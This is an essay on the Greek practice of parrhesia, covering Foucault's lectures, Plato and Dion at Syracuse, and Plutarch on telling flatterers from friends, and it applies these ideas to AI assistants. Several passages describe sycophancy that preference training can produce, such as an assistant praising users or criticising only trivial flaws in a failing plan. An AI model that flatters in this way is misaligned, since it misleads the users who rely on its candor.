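# Parrhesia, or truth-telling at personal risk, as a model for AI candor

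## What parrhesia meant in Greece and how Foucault defined it

Parrhesia is the ancient Greek word for frank speech to someone with power over the speaker. The speaker offers truthful criticism freely, from a sense of duty, and at some risk. A person who practices it is a parrhesiast. The word was used in Greek politics and philosophy from the fifth century BC to the Christian writers of the fifth century AD. The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) made it the subject of his last lectures. One of his main examples was Plato's first visit to Syracuse, the Greek city in Sicily that the tyrant Dionysius the Elder ruled in the early fourth century BC.

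Plutarch tells the story in *Dion*, nearly five centuries after the event. Dion, the young brother-in-law of the tyrant Dionysius, had become Plato's pupil. He assumed that the arguments that had won him over would also persuade Dionysius, so he arranged a meeting. They talked about virtue, mostly courage. Plato argued that tyrants have less courage than anyone, and then that the just live happily and the unjust wretchedly. Dionysius took this personally, and it annoyed him further that the others present were enjoying it. He asked Plato why he had come to Sicily. Plato said he was looking for a virtuous man, and Dionysius replied that he had evidently not found one yet. Dion thought the matter was closed and put Plato on a ship with a Spartan named Pollis, but Dionysius had privately asked Pollis to kill Plato on the voyage or, failing that, to sell him as a slave. Dionysius reasoned that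 slavery would do Plato no harm, since a just man would be happy even as a slave. Plutarch writes that Pollis, "as we are told," sold him on the island of Aegina, which was at war with Athens and had decreed that any Athenian caught there should be sold.

Dion kept his place at court and continued to speak his mind. When Dionysius mocked Gelon, an earlier ruler of the city, by punning on his name and *gelos*, a laughingstock, the other courtiers pretended to find it funny. Dion told Dionysius that he held power because people had trusted him for Gelon's sake, and that because of him nobody would ever trust another man. Plutarch uses the word parrhesia here of Dion, but not of Plato. Foucault discussed both scenes in a lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, published as *12 January 1983* (Foucault, Gros and colleagues, 2010), which calls Plato's encounter "an exemplary scene of parrēsia".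 The pairing is useful because Dionysius punished Plato for speaking frankly but tolerated it from Dion, and neither man could be sure beforehand how he would react.

### The word and its place in Athens

The word *parrhesia* joins *pan*, "everything", to a root for speech, so the political theorist Teresa Bejan (2019), in *Two Concepts of Freedom (of Speech)*, translates "parrhesiast" as "say-it-all". The word's earliest known uses are in the tragedies of Euripides, in the last decades of the fifth century BC. Foucault (1999) discusses six of the plays in *Discourse and Truth*, a set of lectures from 1983. Their characters often talk about parrhesia as something a person can lose or lack. In *The Phoenician Women*, Jocasta asks her son Polyneices what is worst about exile. He answers that an exile cannot speak freely, and she says that this is a slave's life. In *Hippolytus*, Phaedra wants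 her sons to speak their minds in Athens with their heads up, and fears that a parent's disgrace would take this from them. In *Ion*, the hero, a foundling who grew up at Delphi, hopes that his unknown mother is Athenian, because he thinks a foreigner who becomes a citizen in name still has the mouth of a slave.

Two of the plays also contain a bargain. In *The Bacchae*, a herdsman with alarming news asks King Pentheus whether he may speak freely or should hold back, and Pentheus promises not to punish him for the truth. Foucault called this a parrhesiastic contract, or pact, in which a powerful listener who lacks the truth agrees to hear it from a weaker person who has it, and not to harm that person. Nothing enforces the promise, so the pact reduces the herdsman's risk but doesn't remove it. In *Electra*, Clytemnestra lets her daughter say whatever she likes about the murder of Agamemnon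 and keeps her word, but her children kill her soon afterwards. Plutarch records no such promise from Dionysius to Plato at Syracuse.

Athenians had a second term for free speech, *isegoria*, and Bejan argues that modern quarrels over free speech conflate the two. Isegoria was the equal right of citizens to address the assembly. In theory, any citizen in good standing could volunteer when the herald asked who wished to speak (taking bribes or prostitution disqualified a man), but a small number of trained orators and elder statesmen near the front did most of the talking. Parrhesia was the license to say what one pleased, even if it gave offense, whether in the assembly, the marketplace or the theater.

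No procedure secured that license. On Bejan's account, it lasted as long as the powerful chose to tolerate it. In Athens the powerful were usually the majority, who would sometimes shout a speaker down or drag him off the platform, as happened to Plato's brother Glaucon. Foucault also noted that no Athenian law protected a frank speaker from retaliation. The classicist David Konstan, in *The Two Faces of Parrhêsia* (2015), thinks the notion of a right is anachronistic here. Athenians expected to be able to voice unpopular opinions without fear of repression, but that expectation was much weaker than a legal claim.

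Parrhesia also had critics in Athens. In 355 BC the orator Isocrates complained that the Athenians drove everyone from the platform except those who told them what they wanted to hear, so that only reckless speakers in the assembly and comic poets in the theater still enjoyed parrhesia. In the *Republic*, Plato's Socrates disapprovingly describes democracy as a city full of liberty and parrhesia. Both men used the word in its pejorative sense of saying anything at all, without regard for truth or benefit. This sense appears earlier in Euripides' *Orestes*, where a speaker with "a mouth like a running spring" relies on bluster and ignorance to argue for stoning the hero to death. Foucault thought such passages raised a real problem for democracy, which is how a city where everyone may speak can recognize the person who is telling the truth. He also warned that the surviving texts give a lopsided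 view of the debate, since most of them come from writers who distrusted the democracy.

Athens excluded slaves, foreigners and women from citizenship, and so from speaking in the assembly. Other Greek cities did the same, but Bejan notes that Athens, unlike them, admitted the poor, including the men who rowed in the fleet because they could not afford armor. It even paid the poorest to attend. An anonymous critic whom classicists call the "Old Oligarch" complained that slaves and foreigners had isegoria at Athens too, though he may have been exaggerating for comic effect. Foucault held that frank speech in the assembly took more than citizenship. The speaker also had to be among the best of the citizens, with the moral and social qualities that earned a hearing.

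Tragedy allowed frank speech to more kinds of people than the assembly did. Euripides gives it to a herdsman, who is a servant, to Electra, who is living like a slave, and to Ion's mother Creusa, who stands before Apollo's temple and denounces him for raping her. But the herdsman and Electra ask for permission first, and Creusa uses her freedom to accuse and to confess, never to advise the city. A parrhesiast had to be weaker than the listener yet have enough standing to be heard out, and most people who lived in Athens lacked that standing.

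### From the assembly to the court and the soul

After the age of the independent democracies, the main audience for frank speech in Greece became the king. Syracuse was an early example, where a speaker had to persuade a single ruler surrounded by courtiers who laughed at his puns. Under the Hellenistic monarchies, Foucault says, the adviser had a duty to help the king decide well and to keep him from abusing his power. Greek historians came to judge a ruler by whether he accepted unpleasant truths from an honest adviser or, like a tyrant, ignored or punished him. The adviser also spoke on behalf of the king's subjects, who were not present. Frank speech now depended mainly on the characters of the adviser and the king, and had little to do with citizenship.

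Foucault takes his example of a good listener from Aristotle. The Athenian tyrant Pisistratus, touring the countryside, saw a man digging very stony ground and sent an attendant to ask what he got out of it. The man replied "aches and pains", and said Pisistratus ought to have his tenth of those as well. The tyrant was so pleased that he freed the farmer from all taxes. The story is a better example of good listening than of parrhesia, because Aristotle adds that the farmer did not know who was asking, so his answer hardly showed courage.

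The move into philosophy began earlier, with Socrates. He stopped Athenians in the street and told them to attend to wisdom, truth and the state of their souls, which Foucault connects with the Greek *epimeleia heautou*, the care of oneself. In the dialogue *Alcibiades*, he risks angering an ambitious young aristocrat, whom everyone else flatters, by telling him that he must learn to take care of himself before he can take care of Athens. In *Laches*, two famous generals let Socrates cross-examine them, although he is younger and not especially well known. Laches agrees because he saw Socrates behave bravely at the battle of Delium and so knows that he lives up to his fine words. For Foucault, this harmony between speech and life replaced birth and citizenship as the mark of a truth-teller. Dionysius appealed to the same idea in his cruel joke about selling Plato, which was that if the just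 man is happy whatever happens to him, the philosopher should prove it as a slave.

Later schools made frank speech a skill that could be taught. In the first century BC, the Epicurean Philodemus wrote a treatise comparing it to medicine and piloting a ship, where general knowledge is useless without judgment about the particular case and the right moment. Within a school, teachers could also speak frankly to their pupils, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the parrhesiast is always the weaker party. The Cynics, whose hero Diogenes told Alexander the Great to get out of his light, brought frank speech back into public life and taught by scandalous example.

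After the old tyrant died, Dion persuaded the tyrant's son, Dionysius the Younger, to invite Plato back to Syracuse. Plato accepted, and the *Seventh Letter*, which is attributed to him, explains why. Marzocca (2013), in *Philosophical Parrêsia and Transpolitical Freedom*, follows Foucault in reading the journey as a test of whether a ruler would take up philosophy as a way of life, rather than as an attempt to give him a set of laws. Marzocca also warns that a philosopher who devotes himself to a prince's soul may become another docile courtier, while Socrates and the Cynics stayed among the citizens. Dion did not become docile, and he lost his place at court. Rivals persuaded Dionysius that Dion was plotting to take power, and when a letter from Dion to the Carthaginians came to light, Dionysius put him on a small boat and had the sailors leave him in Italy.

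Classicists have found this history too neat. The historian Carol Atack, in *Plato, Foucault and the conceptualisation of parrhēsia*, notes that Foucault conceded, in discussion at Berkeley, that forms of parrhesia he had presented as successive may have coexisted, since the lives of Euripides and Socrates overlapped for decades. Her larger objection is that Socrates holds the power in his conversations. He asks the questions, accepts only a narrow range of answers, and can cite an oracle for his superior wisdom. The people he questions bear the risk, usually of humiliation. He resembles Foucault's weaker speaker mainly in the *Apology*, his defense before the jury that condemned him.

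Atack also notes the dispute over whether Plato wrote the *Seventh Letter*. That dispute and Plutarch's qualification "as we are told" are problems for a biography of Plato, but they matter less for the concept of parrhesia. Foucault wanted to know what Greeks understood frank speech to be, and a scene that later Greeks found exemplary is evidence of that even if it was invented.

### Foucault's lectures

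Foucault came to parrhesia by studying confession and the obligation to tell the truth about oneself in psychiatry, the courts and Christianity. One form of this obligation was the rule that a novice monk must disclose every thought to his spiritual adviser. Michael Maidan, in a review of *"Discourse and Truth" and "Parresia"*, describes a lecture at Grenoble in May 1982 in which Foucault traced that rule back to an older practice where the master had to speak plainly to the pupil instead. Foucault discussed parrhesia in three annual courses at the Collège de France. He took it up in *The Hermeneutics of the Subject*, which ended in 1982, devoted the whole 1983 course to it, published in English as *The Government of Self and Others* (2011), and continued with *The Courage of Truth* in early 1984, before his death that June.

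Foucault rejected the idea of a Socratic or Cynic parrhesia at Grenoble, but Socrates and the Cynics had become central by the time he lectured at the University of California, Berkeley, in October and November 1983. The Berkeley seminar, six lectures in English, contains his most compact definition. Joseph Pearson edited its best-known text in 1985 from tape recordings, and described it as the notes of one of Foucault's auditors. Foucault neither wrote nor corrected it. Pearson cut repetitions, folded the answers to questions into the lectures and revised numerous sentences for readability. This version has been online since 1999 and in print, as *Fearless Speech*, since 2001. A fresh transcription came out in French in 2016 and in English in 2019. Maidan considers it more accurate, and finds that the older text reads more like a summary, without Foucault's exchanges with his audience. The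 tidy order of the definition may therefore owe something to Pearson, but its elements do not, since Maidan finds truth, danger, law and criticism in the new edition too.

Foucault told the Berkeley audience that he wanted to study truth-telling as an activity or a role, not how to check whether a statement is true. He asked who may tell the truth, about what, with what consequences, and in what relation to power. His definition therefore concerns the speaker's situation much more than the content of the speech.

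### The five marks

The Berkeley definition has five parts: frankness, truth, danger, criticism and duty. (The philosopher Daniele Lorenzini, who co-edited the lectures, has since set out seven conditions.) Foucault explains several of the five parts with an example that resembles parrhesia but doesn't qualify, and these counterexamples are the most useful part of the definition.

Frankness means that the speaker holds nothing back, uses the most direct words available, and makes it obvious that the opinion is his own. This excludes the rhetorician, who has techniques for winning over an audience whatever he believes. An example is the herald Talthybius in Euripides' *Orestes*, who praises the dead king, disparages the king's son, and keeps glancing at the friends of the faction in power. Plato at Syracuse meets this standard, but less clearly than one might expect, because by Plutarch's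 account he talked about tyrants in general and left Dionysius to draw the conclusion. Dion was blunter when he rebuked Dionysius over the pun.

A reviewer of *The Government of Self and Others* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review thinks that Foucault separates parrhesia from rhetoric much too sharply. Aristotle held that the speaker's character is an orator's most effective proof, Cicero and Isocrates cared about truth, and frank speech meant to change someone's mind probably needs some art of persuasion. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian even listed parrhesia as a figure of speech, the one that uses no artifice. The objection seems right, but it leaves a narrower distinction in place, which is that a parrhesiast, unlike an orator, must believe what he says.

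The second mark of parrhesia is truth. In the Berkeley version, the parrhesiast's opinion is both sincere and correct, which excludes bad parrhesia, where a babbler says whatever enters his head. Foucault said he had never found an ancient Greek text in which a parrhesiast doubts that he has the truth. The Greeks took good character as the guarantee that a person had access to the truth, and courage as the sign that he was sincere. Foucault thought the question of how such a speaker could be certain he was right was a modern one, foreign to the Greeks.

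In the Paris course of the same year, as the reviewer summarizes it, parrhesia is a sincerely expressed personal conviction rather than factual truth. The Paris wording therefore includes a brave and honest person who is mistaken, while the Berkeley wording excludes him. The reviewer also has a complaint about both versions. Socrates once refused an order to arrest a man, Leon of Salamis, because the arrest was unjust, but he could not have recognized the injustice without knowing something about justice. Courage is decent evidence that a speaker means what he says but poor evidence that he is right, and Foucault says little about where the speaker's knowledge comes from.

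The best-known requirement of parrhesia is that the speaker must face danger for telling the truth. A grammar teacher who tells children a truth he is certain of is not a parrhesiast, because he risks nothing. A king or tyrant generally cannot use parrhesia for the same reason, so the elder Dionysius would not have qualified by making accurate remarks about Plato. The danger need not be death, although Foucault often describes it that way. A man who tells a friend that he is behaving badly is a parrhesiast because he risks the friendship, and so is an orator who risks his popularity by opposing the majority. The harm doesn't have to happen either. Dionysius never punished Dion, but Dion was still a parrhesiast because the tyrant could have punished him.

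The fourth mark, criticism, specifies the source of the danger. Foucault imagines a defendant who sincerely says something true at his trial that the court can use against him. Although he has put himself in danger, he may not be using parrhesia, because the danger in parrhesia comes from the power of the truth to hurt or anger the listener. The speaker must criticize what the listener does or thinks, or confess his own wrongdoing to someone with the power to punish it. The defendant's statement is very close to such a confession, which is perhaps why Foucault says only that he "may not" qualify.

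Criticism in this sense is aimed at someone more powerful, so a pupil who corrects his teacher may be using parrhesia, but a father who scolds his child is not. Much depends on the listener. Plato's claim that the unjust live wretchedly would have been ordinary philosophy among his students in Athens, but it was an accusation when he made it in front of Dionysius.

The last element of Foucault's definition is duty, which requires freedom. The parrhesiast could keep silent but speaks because he thinks he ought to. A person who tells the truth under torture therefore doesn't qualify, however dangerous that truth is, and neither does a criminal whose judges force him to confess. A criminal who voluntarily confesses to someone out of moral obligation does qualify. Plato was a guest who could have kept to safer subjects. His motives for the later journey were more mixed. Plutarch says he went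 mainly out of shame, because he feared people would think him all theory and no action, but also because he hoped to cure all Sicily by reforming one man. Foucault's definition allows such mixed motives, provided the speaker was free to stay silent.

The question of the frank adviser now arises with machines. Today's AI assistants are based on language models, systems that learn from text to produce text, and people consult them about their health, money and marriages. The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator is the business that deploys it in a product, and the user is the person who talks to it. Developers commonly use preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, score highly. People often give high scores to agreement and praise, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users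 or praise them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The courtiers who laughed at Dionysius's pun had the same fault. A user with a bad business plan needs candor, a relevant and unwelcome truth in plain words, and the Greek parrhesiast is the oldest detailed model of someone who supplies it. It is unclear whether a language model can fill that role, because it may not be able to run a risk, mean what it says or choose to speak.

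## How parrhesia differs from other ways of telling the truth

Foucault contrasted Plato's speech at Syracuse with a sentence he considered its exact opposite: "The meeting is open." A chairman who says this opens the meeting by saying it, rather than reporting a fact about it. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performatives, and "I apologize" is another. They work only when the right person says them in the right setting, so a passer-by could not open the meeting by saying the same words.

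When a chairman opens a meeting, convention settles what follows, and everyone in the room knows it beforehand. Dionysius's court had conventions too, but nobody there knew what would follow when Plato said that tyrants lack courage. Foucault says that parrhesia opens an "unspecified risk". Parrhesia also depends more on the speaker's beliefs. A chairman can open a meeting without caring about it, and an insincere apology is still an apology, though a poor one, but a parrhesiast has to believe what he says and stand behind it. Finally, the chairman's office gives his words their force and largely determines what he says, whereas Plato held no office at Syracuse and chose his own words.

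The contrast is slightly too neat. A declaration of war is also a performative, but convention fixes only its immediate result, that two states are now at war, and nobody knows how the war will end. Austin distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as promising or declaring, from the perlocutionary effect, which is what he brings about *by* saying it, such as frightening or persuading someone. Lorenzini, in *Performative, Passionate, and Parrhesiastic Utterance*, argues that parrhesia is mainly a matter of perlocution. Plato's remarks about justice changed nobody's official status and mattered because of their effect on Dionysius.

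### Lorenzini's seven conditions

Lorenzini turns the contrast into seven necessary conditions: no codified effect, freedom, criticism, dangerousness, courageousness, transparency and alethurgy. He partly follows the American philosopher Stanley Cavell's list for "passionate" utterances, such as a jealous lover's reproach, where no convention determines how the other person should answer. Lorenzini applies his conditions to Plato before Dionysius and to a much gentler text, the Roman Stoic Seneca's seventy-fifth letter to his friend Lucilius, written in the first century AD. Lucilius had complained that Seneca's letters were careless in style. Seneca answered that he wanted them to sound like his talk when the two of them sat or walked together, and that he meant every word. Lorenzini points out that neither passage contains the word "truth", which Foucault supplied in his commentary.

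Both cases easily meet the first two conditions. Dionysius might have laughed, argued or changed his behavior, and he did tolerate Dion's bluntness. Lucilius might have followed Seneca's advice, ignored it or stopped writing. Seneca also spoke freely. Although Lucilius had asked for guidance, no office obliged Seneca to give it, and he could have kept to pleasantries.

Parrhesia differs from moral talk in general mainly because it criticizes the listener. Lorenzini requires that the speaker intentionally address someone who has reason, as Dionysius did, to feel that the statement questions how he lives. Seneca's letters are full of moral maxims, but most would not count as parrhesia, because only the sentences he aims at Lucilius's own conduct meet this requirement.

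Danger and courage are harder to find in Seneca's letter. Plato risked his life, while Seneca was writing to a friend who had asked for his help and complained only about the prose. Lorenzini replies with Foucault's point that the speaker may lose the friend, and adds an idea from the historian of philosophy Pierre Hadot, that a real dialogue is a kind of combat, however friendly. In *Introducing The Courage of Truth*, the legal theorist Harcourt says that the emphasis shifts from risk to courage in Foucault's 1984 lectures. Courage here means, at a minimum, being ready to break the relationship that made it possible to speak.

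If the possible loss of a friend counts as danger, the condition becomes easier to meet, perhaps too easy. Most honest criticism between people who care about each other would then be dangerous, and the condition would exclude little besides the grammar teacher and the stranger on a train. Lorenzini is still right to list courage separately, because a speaker can be in some danger without knowing it, as Aristotle's farmer was. Foucault also said in 1984 that parrhesia takes courage from the listener, who has to accept a hurtful truth. Lorenzini includes the listener's courage in the parrhesiastic pact but not in his conditions for parrhesia, since a person can speak frankly to a tyrant who refuses to listen.

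Transparency means speech without artifice, but a speaker can also use plainness for effect. Seneca says he would rather show his thoughts than speak them, and that even in an argument he would not stamp his foot, throw his arms about or raise his voice. He then urges Lucilius to say what he thinks and think what he says, which is itself a rather polished sentence. The orator Demosthenes often told the Athenian assembly that he was speaking with parrhesia, and Atack thinks it would be perverse to deny that this was a rhetorical device.

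The last condition, alethurgy, is Foucault's word for the act that makes a truth manifest, here through the speaker's own conduct. Lorenzini thinks this takes more than sincerity. The parrhesiast must tie himself to his statement by accepting the risk of making it, and his life must agree with it. Plato's conduct matched his subject because he talked about courage to a man who could have him killed. Seneca writes that he not only thinks what he says but loves it, and that a man has kept his commitments if he is the same person when you see him and when you hear him. Foucault, lecturing on this letter at Grenoble, treated that agreement as the core of parrhesia. The standard is awkward for Seneca, who had grown very rich at Nero's court. The historian Tacitus records that an enemy asked which philosopher's teachings had earned Seneca three hundred million sesterces in four years.

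In this condition, "truth" concerns the speaker's bond with the statement, not whether the statement is correct. Lorenzini accepts the British philosopher A. J. Ayer's view that moral judgments such as "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" are neither true nor false in the logician's sense. This idea of truth suits Plato's claims about tyrants better than it suits most of the criticism that advisers have to give. A warning that an army will starve or that a shop will run out of money is true or false no matter who gives it, and the listener needs to know which.

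Lorenzini left the Cynics out because he thought they needed a separate and much longer discussion. In *The Cynic Scandal*, Di Gesu (2021) takes them as the main example and proposes broadening Lorenzini's theory. Di Gesu draws on the American philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that repeated words and acts help to create the social identities they seem merely to express. On this account, parrhesia is a political form of performativity, which Di Gesu calls "communitarian" and offers as a model of radical democracy. The revision suits Diogenes, who did much of his criticizing through the way he lived in public. It is less useful for Seneca's letter or other private advice, where the effect depends on how one person takes it.

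### Prophet, sage, teacher and parrhesiast

In *The Courage of Truth*, Foucault compared the parrhesiast with three other figures whom the Greeks expected to tell the truth.

| Truth-teller | Speaks in the name of | Speaks about | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | A god | Fate and the future | No part of the role, though a king may take the message badly |
| Sage | Wisdom | What is, the nature of things | Little, since the sage may stay silent |
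| Teacher or technician | A tradition of knowledge | A skill | None |
| Parrhesiast | Himself | Ethos, how people live | The relationship with the listener, and at worst his life |

Prophets and sages often speak in riddles and leave the listener to work out the meaning, whereas a parrhesiast has to speak plainly. The category of teacher includes doctors, musicians, shoemakers, carpenters and gymnastics instructors, all of whom pass on what they learned from someone else. Foucault remarked that "you do not need courage to teach". A biology teacher does need courage to explain evolution where the authorities forbid it, but Foucault could answer that in defying them she acts as a parrhesiast as well as a teacher.

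Foucault allowed that one person could combine the roles, and he found all four in Socrates. He thought that medieval preachers joined the prophet's role to the parrhesiast's, and that the universities joined the sage's to the teacher's. In the modern world, Harcourt reports, Foucault now found parrhesia only in combination with something else. Revolutionaries talk about the future somewhat as prophets did, and become parrhesiasts when they criticize their society. Scientists mostly do the teacher's work, but take on the parrhesiast's when they attack prejudices and powerful institutions.

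The ordinary answers of an AI assistant belong to the teacher's role. When someone asks how to poach an egg or what a tax form is for, the assistant passes on what other people have worked out and written down. The answer concerns a skill, rests on a tradition and offends nobody. (The match is imperfect. A carpenter has cut wood, and a language model has only processed text about it. There is also a touch of the prophet when an assistant delivers a warning that its developer or operator has told it to give.)

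The role can change mid-conversation. Suppose a father asks an assistant how to get his nine-year-old daughter to practice the piano. A teacher would suggest twenty minutes at the same time each day, starting with a piece she already plays well. The father then mentions that she cries before most sessions and that he has always regretted giving up the piano at her age, and he asks how to make the sessions longer. The assistant could stay in the teacher's role and suggest breaks and small rewards, or it could switch to parrhesia and say, "I don't think longer sessions will help. From what you describe, you want this more than she does, and I would ask her whether she wants to stop."

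The second answer is about the father rather than the piano. It meets Lorenzini's condition of criticism, it is plain, and nobody can predict whether he will be grateful, argue or close the window. It is certainly candor, but the wording can't settle whether it is also parrhesia. That depends on things such as whether the assistant has anything to lose, could have chosen otherwise or believes what it says.

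The same sentence can inform one listener and reproach another. "Children who practice under pressure often give up the instrument" is information for a student of music education and a reproach to this father. Dionysius could tell without help that Plato meant him, but if the assistant leaves the remark general, the father may not notice the reproach and may take it only as a fact about children.

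### Disputes over Foucault's reading

Foucault's earlier books make the teacher's harmless expertise look much less harmless. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that the human sciences gave prisons and similar institutions their means of controlling people. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he argued that people who believed they were freeing themselves by telling the truth about their desires were helping experts and officials to manage them. He dismissed the hope of separating truth from power as a chimera. Ross (2008), in *Why is ‘speaking the truth’ fearless?*, asks how this fits with Foucault's later admiration for a philosopher who confronts a tyrant with the truth. If truth is an instrument of power, it is not obvious why telling it should be dangerous.

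Ross answers that Foucault uses "truth" in two senses. In the earlier books, truth is something experts claim to find deep inside a person, and finding it gives them authority. In the lectures on parrhesia, truth is an ethical value, and the parrhesiast is an example of someone who lives by it. He usually says what other people could already see but have preferred not to, so he needs a strong will more than special knowledge. The danger he faces is a sign that he is challenging authority instead of relying on it. Ross thinks this reconciles the two periods only in part, because an individual's choice to act bravely does not by itself change a prison or a clinic. She also notes that a lone man facing a tyrant fits poorly with Foucault's account of modern power, which works through institutions and routines far more than through rulers.

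Lorenzini and Tiisala (2023), in *The architectonic of Foucault's critique*, give a fuller reply. In a 1978 lecture, Foucault said that a critic may question how truth produces effects of power and how power uses discourses of truth. Lorenzini and Tiisala assign his histories of confession to the first task and his work on parrhesia to the second. In what they call avowal, a patient who says "I am mad" accepts that description of himself and submits to those who will act on it. A parrhesiast also takes a risk by speaking and binds himself to his words, but he confronts his listener instead of submitting, so they call parrhesia a "counter-avowal". They add that Foucault denied ever having equated knowledge with power, because if the two were the same, he would have had no relation between them to study.

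This resolves the apparent contradiction for Plato at Syracuse. It works less well for the Berkeley definition, under which a criminal who freely confesses to someone able to punish him is using parrhesia, because he confronts nobody and puts himself in the other person's power.

Simpson (2012), in *The Truths We Tell Ourselves*, offers a bolder solution, reading parrhesia as a fiction that can become true. Foucault liked to describe his own histories this way, saying he hoped they would become true after he had written them. The parrhesiast describes the present to bring out possibilities that nobody has acted on, and the description comes true as people, starting with the speaker, begin to live by it. Simpson's best evidence is Foucault's commentary on the advice Plato is supposed to have sent to Dion's followers after Dion's death. In that advice, Plato invites them to test what he says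 and learn by experience that it is true. Simpson denies that this turns parrhesia into self-deception. He argues that a useful fiction has to fit the facts of the present, and that for Foucault the accepted truths are human products too.

The idea suits a reformer who tells a city that it could live differently, but it doesn't suit Plato speaking to Dionysius, because Plato held that unjust men were already wretched, whether or not anyone acted on the thought. Inviting someone to test advice also doesn't make the advice a fiction, since any doctor might invite a patient to test a prescription. The remarks about fiction concern Foucault's own books. Simpson also concedes in a note that at Berkeley Foucault tied Socratic parrhesia to a person's present relation to truth, not to future events.

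Classicists object instead that Foucault misread some of the texts he interpreted. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells the politician Callicles that he has the knowledge, goodwill and parrhesia needed to test another man's soul. Foucault took the compliment at face value and gave it an important place in the history of the concept. Atack, like Sophie Bourgault before her, thinks Socrates is being ironic. Callicles goes on to argue, very frankly, that the best life is the unrestrained pursuit of desire.

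Another case depends on the translation of one sentence in the *Laches*. The Berkeley lectures quote a version in which the general Laches has found Socrates "living up to any fine words however freely spoken", which supports Foucault's idea of a harmony between speech and life. Atack translates the Greek as "deserving of fine words and total frankness". In her reading, Socrates is someone to whom others can safely speak frankly, so the parrhesia in that sentence is theirs rather than his.

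Her most damaging evidence comes from Aristotle, who attributes parrhesia to the "great-souled" man, who is frank because he looks down on other people and is ironic only with his inferiors. Foucault cited the passage for its link between parrhesia and courage but did not comment on the speaker's superiority.

Some of these criticisms can be answered. According to Lorenzini, Foucault treated parrhesia as a historical practice whose meaning changed, so he was not looking for a single definition. The title of his Berkeley course included the word *problematization*, and *Free Speech, Fearless Speech and the Problem of Parrhesia* (2025) likewise stresses how frank speech became a problem in Greek discussions of democracy. Atack herself grants that Foucault also described the parrhesia of a powerful leader, Pericles, and that his readers have often overlooked this. These replies show that he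 didn't need to fit every Greek use of the word into one pattern, but they don't resolve the problems with his reading of the *Gorgias*.

They also leave open how essential danger was. Aristotle recommends parrhesia between friends and between brothers. Atack explains that such people have no need to flatter each other and lose no standing by being open, so on this reading friendship makes frankness safe. Lorenzini, by contrast, could find danger in Seneca's letter only by supposing that frankness puts a friendship at risk.

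## How the ancients told a frank friend from a flatterer

People who want honest criticism have to work out who is giving it to them, which is hard because a skilled flatterer can scold as well as praise. Glad's *Introduction to Philodemus' On Frank Criticism* explains why Greek writers came to worry about this. In democratic Athens, friends were ideally equals and took frankness between them for granted. Once kings and rich patrons had favors to hand out, their companions had a reason to flatter them. Some flatterers learned to imitate frankness, so writers on friendship looked for ways to catch them.

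Plutarch wrote a long essay on this problem, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*). He addressed it to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene, and the notes to the 1927 English translation suggest that Philopappus probably needed the warning. Plutarch begins by saying that everyone is his own first and greatest flatterer. A man who loves himself naturally wants to have good qualities, but he also comes to believe that he already has them, so the flatterer only has to confirm it.

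Powerful people are the easiest victims of flattery because they hear the most praise. Plutarch quotes the philosopher Carneades as saying that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except how to ride. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling opponents let themselves be thrown, but a horse doesn't know whose son is on its back and throws anyone who can't ride. Plutarch's remedy is to review one's own faults regularly, because someone who keeps finding them will want a friend who points them out.

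Foucault took two tests for recognizing a frank friend from Plutarch's essay. The friend's conduct should match his words, and his tastes and opinions should stay the same over time. A flatterer has no settled character, so he changes to suit his company. Plutarch also recommends watching how the man treats your other friends, since a true friend is glad you have them and a flatterer tries to keep them away. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a bad painter of cocks who told his servant to chase real ones away from the picture. All these tests take time and require the listener to see the man in other company.

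### Rebukes that please

Agis of Argos would have been hard to recognize as a flatterer, because he put his compliment inside a rebuke. Plutarch says that when Alexander the Great gave a jester some expensive presents, Agis was jealous and shouted that this was grossly absurd. Alexander angrily asked what he had said. Agis replied that it upset him to see all the sons of Zeus take such pleasure in flatterers and ridiculous people. Heracles had enjoyed the Cercopes, a pair of tricksters, Dionysus had his Sileni, and now Alexander was just the same. Calling Alexander the son of a god was a compliment, but until Agis did so, anyone in the room would have taken him for a parrhesiast, since he was bluntly criticizing a king who was visibly angry with him.

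A Roman senator flattered the emperor Tiberius by pretending to criticize him. He announced that free men ought to speak frankly, waited for silence, and then accused Tiberius of ruining his health by working too hard for everyone else. Plutarch says the orator Cassius Severus remarked that such frankness would kill the senator.

Plutarch thought these cases fairly harmless. He was more worried about flatterers who accuse a person of the opposite of his real fault. Himerius, an Athenian flatterer, told one of the stingiest rich men in the city that he was a careless spendthrift who would starve along with his children. When Antony was infatuated with Cleopatra, his friends scolded him for being cold and haughty to her. He enjoyed this more than praise, and it deepened his infatuation.

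Flatterers also criticize real faults, provided the faults don't matter. Plutarch says that a flatterer asked to look over a wretched piece of writing will complain about the rough paper and the careless copyist. One of the Ptolemies liked to be thought a scholar, and his courtiers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them objected to his cruelty. An AI assistant that corrected only the headings in a hopeless business plan would be doing the same thing, and few people would recognize it as sycophancy.

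Foucault left these counterfeits out when he discussed the essay at Berkeley. Sunčič (2007), in *Svoboda govora in prilizovanje v Plutarhovem Kako razlikovati prilizovalca od prijatelja*, complains that he concentrated on self-love and neglected flattery altogether. That is overstated, because Foucault presented both of his tests as ways to tell a truth-teller from a flatterer. But omitting the counterfeits matters, since neither test would reliably expose Agis. A man can speak and live gruffly for years without ever saying anything his patron minds hearing. The listener also has to ask what the criticism would require him to change. Antony's friends rebuked him, for example, but heeding them meant spending more time with Cleopatra.

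Real friends can get frankness wrong as well. Plutarch compares it to a medicine that does nothing but cause pain when given at the wrong time. A harsh critic who constantly blames his friends drives them toward flatterers, who are more pleasant. Some critics mistake abuse for frankness, and Plutarch calls hurting a friend without helping him the most shameful way to prove that one is not a flatterer. He wants frankness to be a mean between flattery and abuse. He also thinks a critic's frankness will be irresistible if he passes over the wrongs his friend has done him and speaks up for other people.

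The advice about grievances also helps the listener, because it removes one obvious selfish motive for criticism. The advice about tact makes it harder for him to tell a friend from a flatterer. A considerate friend mixes blame with kindness and waits for the right moment, and a clever flatterer who adds a little blame to his praise may sound much the same.

### Judging critics by how they live

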